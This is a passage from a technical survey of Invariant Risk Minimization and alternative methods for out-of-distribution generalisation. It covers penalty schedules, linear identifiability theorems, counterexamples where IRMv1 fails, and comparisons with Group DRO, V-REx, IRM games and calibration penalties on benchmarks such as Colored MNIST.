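The 66.9% figure therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a nearly invariant predictor on this problem, but not that someone without labelled test data would find it. Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with squared error, using random settings from the same ranges. IRMv1 generally had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the run that did best on the training objective had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero.

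Later work on Colored MNIST has often used the test environment in similar ways. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) selects models by their accuracy on validation data from the test distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also chose the ranges of settings for every method by looking at test performance, which it calls "quite difficult to avoid" on this dataset.

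### Why λ rises during training

The search kept λ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 steps before raising it. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result, reports that if the penalty is too strong from the start, the network learns to give the same output for every image. Accuracy then stays at 50%, because a constant output has no penalty and training cannot recover from it. If the penalty is too weak, the network behaves as it does under ERM, with more than 80% training accuracy and about 10% test accuracy. Starting with no penalty and increasing it gradually brought test accuracy above 60%, although training remained unstable.

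The worked example shows how gradient descent can get trapped. Suppose a predictor uses only the true feature and starts with θ close to zero, much as a new network starts with outputs close to zero. Its penalty in each environment is θ²(q − 0.75)², where q is the predicted probability. This is zero at θ = 0 and at the correct value of 1.099, but positive in between. The risk falls throughout this range, but once λ exceeds about 16, the weighted penalty rises faster than the risk falls over part of it, so the objective increases there. With λ = 100, gradient descent stops at about θ = 0.02, where the predicted probability is 0.505 instead of 0.75. The objective favors the true feature only when λ is at least 18.6, and any λ that large also prevents gradient descent from reaching the correct value from a start near zero. An initial period of ordinary training moves the network past the region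 where the objective would increase before the penalty becomes strong.

Experiments on Colored MNIST confirm that the starting point matters. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested IRMv1 and eight other methods with five penalty weights each. Every method failed from a random start at every weight. IRMv1 reached 54.0% test accuracy without ordinary training beforehand and 68.9% with it, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on shape alone. The amount of ordinary training also mattered, and too much of it lowered some methods' performance by more than 20%. These figures favour the methods because Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty weight and the stopping point by test accuracy.

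Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on images without the misleading colour, so that they started at the correct solution, and then applied the largest penalty weight in each method's range. Test accuracy fell for all six methods they report, including IRMv1, as the networks drifted back towards using colour. They suggest that the penalty may be too weak to keep the network at the correct solution, or that solutions that use colour may also satisfy it.

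Raising λ too late is also risky. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) shows that IRM reduces to ERM once a model overfits its training data. If a large network has memorised every training example and predicts each label with near certainty, its loss is close to zero in every environment. The gradients in the penalty are then also close to zero, whatever features the network uses. IRM methods that worked in typical settings performed much worse when the model was slightly larger or the training set slightly smaller.

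The optimiser also matters at the switch. Many networks train with Adam, which adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients. When λ jumps, those averages still reflect the old objective, and *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* reports better results for IRMv1 on Colored MNIST after clearing them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* found that a lower learning rate after the switch seemed to stabilise training, and suggests that a period of plain ERM can probably replace more delicate schedules for λ.

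The final value of λ has no natural scale. Searches on Colored MNIST have used ranges from 50 to 5,000, from 10 to 100,000 and, in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), from 10,000 to 100,000. Experiments in *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) on text and image data, including a dataset of tweets, needed values between 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ to make the penalty comparable to the loss. Values that large imply gradients of around 10⁻⁷ or less, close to the limit of precision in 32-bit arithmetic. Setting λ to zero gives ERM, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose any other value.

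## What is proved about IRM and where it fails

IRM trains on a few environments but is meant to predict well in all environments, including unseen ones. The theoretical question is therefore when a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across unseen ones. For linear models, this invariance extends to unseen environments if there are enough training environments. For nonlinear models, and for IRMv1 as a substitute for the exact condition, most known results are counterexamples.

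### The linear theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the following holds in every environment:

Y = γᵀZ₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

The label depends on hidden invariant features Z₁ and on noise ε, which has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The remaining features, Z₂, may be correlated with the noise in any way, so they can help predict the label in one environment and make predictions worse in another. The model receives only X, a d-dimensional linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂. Some linear map can recover Z₁ from X.

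The theorem concerns a linear representation Φ of rank r, which means that its output has r independent dimensions. If Φ elicits an invariant predictor across the training environments, that predictor is also invariant across all environments, provided that the training environments are varied enough and number more than

d − r + d/r.

The standard version of BERT represents a text as 768 numbers. If Φ keeps half of those dimensions, then d = 768 and r = 384, and the theorem requires more than 384 + 2 = 386 environments. If Φ keeps a single dimension, the theorem requires more than 1,535 environments, while most experiments use two.

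Environments are "varied enough" if, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors 𝔼[XXᵀ]x − 𝔼[Xε] from each environment together span more than d − r dimensions. Random splits of one dataset do not meet this condition because every split gives the same vector. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that failures are otherwise rare, in the sense that the covariances that cause them have measure zero.

The proof is short. Let v be the weights that the invariant predictor puts on X, and let v* be the weights of the correct predictor, γᵀZ₁. The predictor is optimal on top of Φ in every training environment, so the normal equations hold there. They imply that Φ maps the vector

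qᵉ = 𝔼[XXᵀ](v − v*) − 𝔼[Xε]

to zero in each environment e. A representation of rank r maps only d − r dimensions to zero. But if v differed from v*, the variety condition with x = v − v* would make the vectors qᵉ span more dimensions than that. So v must equal v*.

The theorem does not assume a causal graph, Gaussian data or a particular kind of intervention. Its requirement on the environments is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-variable regression example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, but two are enough for IRM to select "predict X₁". Arjovsky and colleagues call the bound pessimistic for this reason. They hoped to prove a similar result for nonlinear representations, with each new environment removing one degree of freedom, but could not find a suitable definition of variety among environments.

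### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that this result doesn't establish the rank of the solution to the IRM objective, so it gives no guarantee for a trained model. They also point out that it doesn't cover cases with fewer environments.

They study classification with a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

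z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I) and z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I).

The invariant features z_c have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The d_e environmental features z_e have a mean and variance that differ between environments. The model is trained on unlimited data from E environments, and its input is a function of z_c and z_e that loses no information.

If this function and Φ are both linear and E is greater than d_e, every useful predictor that meets the IRM condition does not use the environmental features, apart from degenerate cases. If E is instead at most d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features meets the condition and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it over the invariant one. If half of BERT's 768 dimensions were environmental, IRM would need at least 385 environments, almost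 the same number as in the 2019 theorem.

The proof of failure looks for a direction p in the space of environmental features such that

p·μ_e = σ_e² × constant

in every environment. This is a system of E equations in d_e unknowns, so it has a solution when E is at most d_e. The best coefficient for a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so along this direction it is the same in every environment.

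Suppose, for example, that there are two shortcuts, each with variance 1. For positive examples, their means are 2 and 0.5 in one training environment, and 0.5 and 2 in the other. For negative examples, the means have the opposite signs. Either shortcut used alone has a best coefficient of 4 in one environment and 1 in the other, so IRM would reject it. But in both environments their sum has mean 2.5 and variance 2, so its best coefficient is always 2.5.

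If we add an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, it predicts the label with 84% accuracy by itself. IRM and ERM then select the same linear predictor, which combines this feature with the sum of the shortcuts and is right 98% of the time in both training environments. If both shortcuts reverse, the predictor's accuracy falls to 15%. A third training environment in which both means are 1 would expose the problem, because the best coefficient for the sum would be 2 there. If we plot each environment as a point whose coordinates are the two means, a line always passes through two points but usually not through three.

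The spurious part can even predict the label better than the invariant part. In this example, the sum of the shortcuts alone predicts the label correctly 96% of the time, so a predictor that ignores the invariant feature would meet the IRM condition and beat the best invariant predictor in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the signal along p is stronger than the signal in the invariant features.

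They also ran IRM on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features and 99.8% using the environmental ones. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed badly when the environmental correlations reversed, though with exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution. With more than six, it came close to the best invariant predictor, but training still often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned λ and the learning rate carefully.

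These thresholds assume that the environmental means vary in as many directions as they can. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way. This helps to explain why IRM succeeds with two environments on Colored MNIST, where the shortcut is a single colour. Zhou and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the spurious features have the same means in every environment.

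Other recent work gives conditions that the environments must meet, rather than a required number of environments. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) proves that the data identify the true set of invariant variables under three conditions: leaving out a true variable breaks invariance, adding a spurious one breaks it too, and spurious variables cannot exactly compensate for missing true ones. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives small examples in which two environments leave two candidate sets of variables and adding a third leaves only one.

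### Nonlinear predictors outside the training range

Adding environments helps less when Φ can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on almost all the training data and like ERM almost everywhere else.

The construction begins with a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment, in the space of environmental features. In high dimensions, nearly all the examples from a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, so a ball with a slightly larger radius contains almost all of them. Inside the balls, Φ outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it also outputs the environmental features, and the classifier uses both with the weights that ERM would choose.

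With 384 environmental features and balls whose radius is 1.4 times the typical distance, at most e⁻⁴⁸, or about 10⁻²¹, of the training data lies outside the balls. The gradient penalty is roughly proportional to the square of this share, so it is zero in practice. The risk does not rule out the predictor either, because the ERM weights lower the risk on the few examples outside the balls.

If a test environment's means are far from all the training means, almost all its data fall outside the balls. The predictor is then equivalent to ERM, and it is wrong more than 97% of the time if the environmental correlations reverse strongly enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM has no real advantage in this setting, because ERM already works when the test data resemble the training data, and an IRM solution can fail in the same way as ERM when they don't. The argument also applies to several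 alternatives to IRM, including the equal-risk method REx.

This theorem shows that a bad solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation in effect memorise them. Still, no objective computed from the training data could reliably distinguish this predictor from the invariant one, so good performance in environments far from the training ones must depend partly on the kinds of function that the network and its training tend to produce.

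### Zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found that IRM can fail even without high dimensions or distant environments. They use the same two binary features as the example in the previous section, an abstract version of Colored MNIST. The true feature now matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The shortcut matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment.

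The table compares four predictors, using half the squared error as the loss. The two output columns apply when the true feature indicates the label +1, and the signs reverse when it indicates −1. The IRMv1 row gives the limit as λ becomes very large.

| Predictor | Output if shortcut agrees | Output if shortcut disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 / 0.16 | 0.28 |
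| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 |

Full IRM ignores the shortcut, as intended. IRMv1 relies on it even more than ERM does and has a higher test loss, although its penalty is exactly zero. The first three predictors differ only in their confidence. They always predict the same label, so all three are right 90% of the time.

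The penalty is zero because two errors cancel out. When the features agree, the best prediction is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so an output of 0.956 is too confident. When they disagree, the best predictions are 0.385 and 0.5, so an output of 0.294 is not confident enough. Scaling all the outputs up would reduce the second error but increase the first, and the IRMv1 penalty tests only this kind of scaling. A nonlinear classifier on top could correct the two outputs separately, but the corrections would differ between environments, so the predictor fails the full IRM condition.

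Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors, worked out exactly when this happens and shared the derivation with Kamath and colleagues. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, where X₁ is the true feature and X₂ the shortcut. Let a and b be their correlations with the label, so that a = 0.8 everywhere and b is 0.6 or 0.5 in training. The penalty is zero if

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂

in every environment. Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, and then w₁ is either a or zero. The other is

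w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)).

With a = 0.8, these weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, and the positive sign gives the IRMv1 predictor in the table.

Adding more environments would not remove this solution. The equation is linear in b, so if it holds for two values of b, it holds for all of them. IRMv1 still returns the same predictor as long as the shortcut matches the label more than about 72% of the time in every training environment. Increasing λ makes things worse by moving the weight on the shortcut from ERM's 0.25 towards 0.33.

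The extra solutions exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, which means that the true feature disagrees with the label less than 14.6% of the time or, symmetrically, more than 85.4% of the time. In Colored MNIST it disagrees 25% of the time, so the benchmark's label noise happens to rule out these solutions for IRMv1. For cross-entropy, the 14.6% limit drops to about 7.7%.

The result answers Arjovsky and colleagues' open question of whether the two terms of the objective fail to rule out some non-invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier with many inputs allows exactly the same predictors as the single multiplier in IRMv1, so only a nonlinear classifier can rule out the remaining non-invariant ones.

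In experiments with neural networks on coloured digits, the failure was milder than the theory predicts. With the noise level from the table, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed shape and colour separately, a design closer to the two-feature model.

### Several invariant predictors, and noisy estimates of invariance

More than one predictor can satisfy even the full IRM condition, and the one with the lowest training risk may not be the best in other environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂ are both invariant. The first always has a loss of 0.47, while the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3·X₂, whose loss in other environments can approach 0.5,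 the loss from always predicting zero. Requiring equal losses across environments would avoid this mistake, but would also reject good predictors when some environments are noisier than others.

Whether invariance carries over to new environments also depends on how the environments are related. If only the reliability of colour changes during training, and the reliability of shape starts to change later, no amount of training data will reveal the later change. Kamath and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the probabilities are analytic functions of some underlying parameter, so that their behaviour over any small range determines them everywhere. Under this assumption, if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, two randomly chosen environments almost always identify every predictor that satisfies full IRM. For the weaker IRMv1 condition, they could prove this only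 with a continuous range of training environments.

Finite samples cause a separate problem. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to tolerate small departures from invariance, because its objective changes smoothly with the data. Kamath and colleagues tested this with three environments in which the true feature disagreed with the label exactly 25% of the time. IRM found the right predictor, even with the penalty enforced strictly. They then changed the three rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as one might measure in a sample, and made similar changes to the shortcut. The strict version returned zero for every input, because no other predictor satisfied the condition exactly. IRMv1 with a moderate λ was barely affected, but beyond a certain λ it switched abruptly to the zero predictor. The best λ therefore depends on the amount of data, and should probably grow with it.

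### When IRM beats ordinary training

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how much data the two methods need and finds that the comparison depends on why the environments differ. It analyses a version of IRM that minimises risk among predictors whose penalty is below a tolerance ε.

Under *covariate shift*, the environments differ only in their inputs, and the best prediction for any given input is the same everywhere. In this case, ERM and IRM both converge to the right predictor. For a large set of candidate predictors, the two methods need almost the same number of examples, so IRM offers no clear benefit.

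The situation is different if some features are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it. ERM then keeps using them even with unlimited data. In linear models with enough varied environments, IRM comes within √ε of the correct weights, with high probability, if the number of examples exceeds

(16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2|H|/δ).

Here L′ is a bound on the gradients in the penalty, |H| is the number of candidate predictors and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Halving the distance from the correct weights therefore takes sixteen times as much data. The number of environments required is a larger obstacle, because it grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions for linear relationships and to the p-th power of that number for polynomials of degree p. With 768 dimensions and quadratic relationships, the requirement is on the order of 590,000 environments.

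Experiments on variants of Colored MNIST agree with this division:

- In the original version, colour depends on the label, and IRM does much better than ERM.
- In a second version, colour depends on whether the label noise flipped the label. IRM's test error is 45% and ERM's is 70%, so IRM is better but close to guessing.
- In a third version there is no label noise. The experimenters colour the digits at random and then keep more of the images whose colour matches the label. Neither method is clearly better.

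In the third version, colour is as strongly correlated with the label as in the original. But once the digit's shape is known, colour gives no further information about the label, so ERM is less likely to rely on it.

### Labels that the invariant features fully determine

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) examine this last case in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They call invariant features *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and argue that most human-labeled datasets have such features. For example, a person who labels a photograph of a cow normally looks at the animal, not the grass. Arjovsky and colleagues had already suggested that ERM should do well on such tasks, since the relation between input and label is stable. But ERM may still fail, and IRM may fail in the same way.

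In a simple example, the label equals an invariant bit, and a spurious bit matches it at a rate that varies between environments. Suppose a classifier gives the invariant bit a weight of 1 and the spurious bit a weight of 0.9, and predicts "positive" when the total is above 0.95. It is right for all four combinations of the bits, so its error is zero in every environment. If the risk is the error rate, no classifier can do better in any environment, so this one counts as invariant. Adding more environments of this kind would not rule it out. But if the spurious feature later takes the value 3, the total is at least 2.7 and the classifier predicts "positive" whatever the invariant bit is.

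In linear regression, an invariant rule can extend to values that never occurred in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed in linear classification. If the invariant features can take values outside the training range, no algorithm is certain to succeed, because several boundaries fit the training data equally well and differ only outside that range. Even when the invariant features stay within the range, invariance alone may not be enough, as the example shows.

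Their repair adds an *information bottleneck*, a constraint that favours representations carrying less information about the input. In the example, suppose that the two bits match 90% of the time. The weighted total takes four values and carries 1.47 bits of information on average, while the invariant bit carries 1. Both give zero error, so the bottleneck selects the invariant bit. Ahuja and colleagues prove that invariance and the bottleneck together succeed in linear classification with fully informative features, as long as the invariant features stay within their training range. The combination also keeps IRM's guarantees when the invariant features are only partly informative. The bottleneck alone can fail in that case, because keeping a spurious feature can reduce prediction error.

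### Networks that fit every training example

Most of these results assume unlimited data, or at least a model that cannot memorise its training set. Pretrained language models usually have far more parameters than a text classification dataset has examples, so they can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A model with this much capacity is *over-parameterised*, and one that fits every training label *interpolates* the data.

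The formula for the penalty shows why IRM reduces to ERM on such a model, as Lin found. Let m be the margin of an example, the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the other one. With cross-entropy, the example contributes

−m/(1 + eᵐ)

to the gradient in the penalty. This is −0.27 for a margin of 1, −0.034 for a margin of 5 and −0.00045 for a margin of 10. If every example has a margin of 10, the penalty is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and multiplying it by a λ of 10,000 gives only 0.002. The model can therefore satisfy the penalty just by becoming more confident on the training data. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) proves a formal version of this claim: on data that a model can separate perfectly, the IRMv1 penalty favours large margins.

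Its main theorem applies more broadly, to any algorithm that interpolates the training data, whatever its objective. In the linear classification problem that the paper studies, such an algorithm should fail to learn an invariant classifier. In simulations, several popular invariance methods did interpolate when the model was over-parameterised, so the theorem is relevant to them.

Arjovsky and colleagues noted that when many solutions fit the training data, standard training tends to choose a simple one, and that shortcuts are often simpler than the true relationship. They expected an invariance penalty to counteract this preference, but it cannot do so if the model has memorised the training data and thereby already reduced the penalty to almost nothing.

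*Malign Overfitting* proposes a two-stage method that provably avoids the problem in its setting. The first stage trains a separate classifier on half of the data from each of two environments, and these classifiers may interpolate. The second stage combines them using two weights, chosen to satisfy an invariance condition on the other half of the data. Two weights are too few to memorise the held-out examples, so differences between the environments remain visible.

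## Other ways to enforce invariance

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a predictor's output would lower its risk in some environment. Researchers have proposed several replacements for this check, most of which still aim for an invariant predictor but measure departures from invariance differently. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) has the simpler aim of keeping the worst-case risk low.

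### Group DRO and the range of the training groups

Group DRO divides the training data into groups g and minimises the highest risk among them:

minimise max R^g(f) over f, with the maximum taken over the groups.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, apply group distributionally robust optimization to large neural networks. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, then alternates between increasing the weights of groups with high loss and updating the model on the weighted loss. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

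The risk on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Group DRO therefore protects against every mixture of the training groups but guarantees nothing outside that range. In the worked example for IRMv1, the true feature matches the label 75% of the time, and the shortcut matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In mixtures of these environments, the shortcut's match rate stays between 80% and 90%. A predictor that relies on the shortcut has its higher risk at 80%, so Group DRO in effect trains for that environment alone. If the features make their errors independently, the shortcut contributes 1.386 to the resulting predictor's logit and the true feature contributes 1.099, so the predictor follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. It is therefore wrong 90% of the time if the shortcut's match rate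 falls to 10%.

Grouping the same data differently changes what Group DRO learns. If one group contains the examples where the shortcut matches the label and another contains the rest, their mixtures cover every match rate from 0% to 100%, and Group DRO then returns the predictor based on the true feature alone. But forming these groups requires already knowing the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues did this for MultiNLI, using six groups defined by the label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The smallest group, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. When they trained BERT until it fitted nearly every training example, Group DRO (66.4%) barely beat ERM (65.7%), because the loss was close to zero in every group under either objective. With early stopping,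 Group DRO reached 77.7% and ERM 66.0%, while average accuracy was 81.4% for Group DRO and 82.8% for ERM. Sampling all groups equally often did not help. It gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, apparently because training overemphasised the rare group.

### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation (REx) extends Group DRO by allowing negative weights on some environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes this as moving outside the range of the training distributions instead of interpolating between them.

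In the worked example, the best predictor that uses only the shortcut has risks of 0.509 and 0.336 in the two environments. The true feature has a risk of 0.562 in both, so Group DRO would select the shortcut of the two. With a weight of 8 on the first environment and −7 on the second, the shortcut's weighted risk rises to 1.72. This equals its risk in an environment where it matches the label 10% of the time, since 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. The true feature's risk stays at 0.562 because the weights add up to one. Larger negative weights magnify any difference between the risks, so in the limit the training risks must be equal.

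Krueger and colleagues found that a penalty on the variance of the risks was simpler, more stable and more effective. This version is called V-REx:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + λ Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)) over f,

where m is the number of environments. Setting λ to zero gives ERM. The shortcut's risks have a variance of 0.0075, so the true feature has the lower objective of the two once λ exceeds about 37. V-REx needs only the risk in each environment, not the second derivatives that IRMv1 requires. However, a model can also reduce the variance by doing worse in the easiest environment. Krueger and colleagues accept this cost because higher training risk can be necessary for good OOD performance.

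They prove that equal risks identify the direct causes of Y in a linear structural equation model if the noise in Y is the same in every environment and the data include three different interventions on each of the other variables. Equal risks give a quadratic equation for each variable, which has at most two solutions, so the third intervention rules out any wrong answer. With 768 variables, this would take 2,304 interventions.

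On Colored MNIST, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* reports 68.7% test accuracy for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM, using settings tuned on the test environment. V-REx also did better in three variants where the environments differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. But in DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, V-REx, IRM and ERM all scored about 52% on Colored MNIST when models were selected using only data from the training environments.

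### Unequal label noise

Colored MNIST suits V-REx because the label noise is 25% in every environment. The three-variable regression example shows what happens when the noise varies. There, the predictor aX₁ + bX₂ has the risk

(a + b − 1)²σ₁² + (b − 1)²σ_Y² + b²,

where σ₁² is the variance of X₁ and σ_Y² is the variance of the noise in Y. Both variances are 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The risks can be equal only if a = 0 and b = 1, which gives the rule "predict X₂". V-REx therefore selects the effect of Y when λ is large, while IRMv1 selects its cause, X₁.

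If the noise in X₂ varied instead, equal risk would require b = 0, and V-REx would find the right rule. Krueger and colleagues' experiments on larger versions of this example follow the same pattern. With constant noise in Y, V-REx and IRM both estimated the weights with mean squared errors below 0.01. With varying noise, the error in one version reached 19.2 for V-REx, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of Y from each environment's risk did not solve the problem, and it made the results worse where V-REx had worked.

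Risks can also differ because one source contains more difficult texts, even if the annotators are equally careful everywhere. Suppose the right predictor errs on 5% of clear reviews and 30% of ambiguous ones. If 80% of the reviews are clear in one source and 20% in another, its error rates are 10% and 25%, and V-REx penalises it. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) proposes comparing weighted risks instead. In this example, weighting each kind of review by its frequency in the other source makes the two risks equal. However, the weights must depend on the invariant features, which the method is still learning.

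### A separate classifier for each environment

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, keep IRM's original condition but replace the gradient penalty with a game. Each environment has its own classifier wᵉ on a shared representation Φ, and predictions use the average of the m classifiers:

w_av = (1/m) Σₑ wᵉ.

Training adjusts each wᵉ to reduce the risk of the averaged predictor in environment e, while the other classifiers stay fixed. The process reaches a *Nash equilibrium* when no change to a single wᵉ would lower the risk in environment e.

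Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, as long as sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose the average is not optimal in environment e, where w′ would do better. Replacing wᵉ with m·w′ minus the sum of the other classifiers makes the average equal to w′, which improves the result in e, so the original classifiers were not at equilibrium. Because the classifiers may be nonlinear, the game can rule out the predictors with zero IRMv1 penalty that Kamath and colleagues found.

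If Φ outputs only the shortcut from the worked example, the best logit for the averaged classifier is 1.386 in the first environment and 2.197 in the second. The first classifier keeps lowering the average to 1.386 and the second keeps raising it to 2.197. Each full round leaves the first classifier 1.62 lower and the second 1.62 higher, so there is no equilibrium. If Φ outputs the true feature, the best logit is 1.099 in both environments, and the two classifiers can reach an equilibrium at that value.

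Limiting the size of the weights guarantees that linear classifiers have an equilibrium, but Ahuja and colleagues' proof that this equilibrium is invariant applies only if no classifier ends up at the limit. In the shortcut example, the second classifier would stop at its limit, and the average would settle at 1.386 and still rely on the shortcut.

With neural networks, the classifiers take turns making gradient steps, and nothing guarantees that they converge. On a coloured version of Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, training accuracy swung between about 88% and 75% as the averaged predictor relied more and then less on colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when training accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The better of their two variants reached 70.2% test accuracy on this dataset, compared with 55.3% for IRM. On Colored MNIST, the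 better variant scored 59.9% and IRM 62.8%, but the standard deviation across runs was 2.7 points for the game and 9.6 for IRM. A follow-up, *Linear Regression Games* (2020), provides convergence guarantees for linear regression.

### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the examples given a probability of 0.9 are positive. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require this in every environment:

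𝔼[Y | f(X) = α, E = e] = α

for every environment e and every probability α that f outputs there. If patients with a predicted probability of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something that differs between the hospitals, even though its average is right.

A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is invariant. Conversely, adjusting an invariant classifier's outputs can calibrate it in every environment without increasing its squared error. For linear classifiers and Gaussian features, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration removes all d_s spurious features with more than 2d_s sufficiently varied training environments. With 384 spurious features, the theorem requires at least 769 environments.

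Their training penalty, CLOvE, adds up the following quantity over environments:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢ − pᵢ)(cⱼ − pⱼ) k(pᵢ, pⱼ).

Here n is the number of examples, pᵢ is the model's confidence in its prediction for example i, and cᵢ is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The function k measures how similar two confidence levels are. Unlike IRMv1, CLOvE does not let overconfidence at one level cancel underconfidence at another. In the two-feature problem of Kamath and colleagues, CLOvE is zero only for the correct invariant classifier and the constant classifier, and the ordinary loss rules out the constant one.

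Calibration can also help choose between trained models without using test data. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE on Colored MNIST. The average calibration error on held-out data from the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with OOD accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

They also tested calibration on text, using BERT to detect toxicity in CivilComments, a dataset of online comments whose environments are based on demographic groups. They compared CLOvE with two methods that adjust a trained model's probabilities using validation data. "Naive" calibration pools the environments, while "robust" calibration minimises the error in the worst one.

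| Original training | No calibration | Naive | Robust | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| IRM | 40.6% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Group DRO | 71.7% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 80.1% |

The table's caption labels these figures average group accuracy, although the text discusses worst-case performance. For ERM, naive calibration accounts for 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained with CLOvE. Naive calibration does not use the environments and preserves the ranking of the comments, so it can change accuracy only by changing which comments fall above the decision threshold. Most of the improvement on this dataset is therefore not evidence for invariance.

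Like the IRMv1 penalty, calibration on training data reveals little once a model has memorised the examples, because correct predictions made with near certainty are almost perfectly calibrated.

### Matching feature distributions

Another approach makes the features themselves similar across environments. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced one such method and tested it on sentiment analysis and image tasks. The method trains a second classifier to predict which environment each example came from, using the features. A *gradient reversal layer* between the features and this classifier leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. As the classifier learns to tell the environments apart, the representation therefore learns to make them indistinguishable. *Unsupervised and Interpretable Domain Adaptation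 to Rapidly Filter Tweets for Emergency Services* (2020) uses the same layer to make features of tweets less specific to one crisis.

CORAL (correlation alignment) avoids the second classifier by comparing covariance matrices. *Deep CORAL* (2016) applies it to the features inside a neural network, with the penalty

(1/4d²) ‖C₁ − C₂‖²,

where C₁ and C₂ are the covariance matrices of the d features in two environments, and the squared norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. This is cheap to compute, but *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) notes that it may not preserve structure beyond these second-order statistics.

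Both methods can use unlabelled text from where the classifier will run, which helps when labels are expensive. But neither compares the relationship between features and labels, so both perform poorly when class proportions differ between the sources. For such cases, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a lower bound on the combined error on the two sources. The bound rises as the feature distributions get closer, and it applies even when they match only partially. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that using a different representation for each source does not avoid the problem.

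Comparing features within each class removes this particular conflict. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, require a predictor to have the same average output for a given label in every environment:

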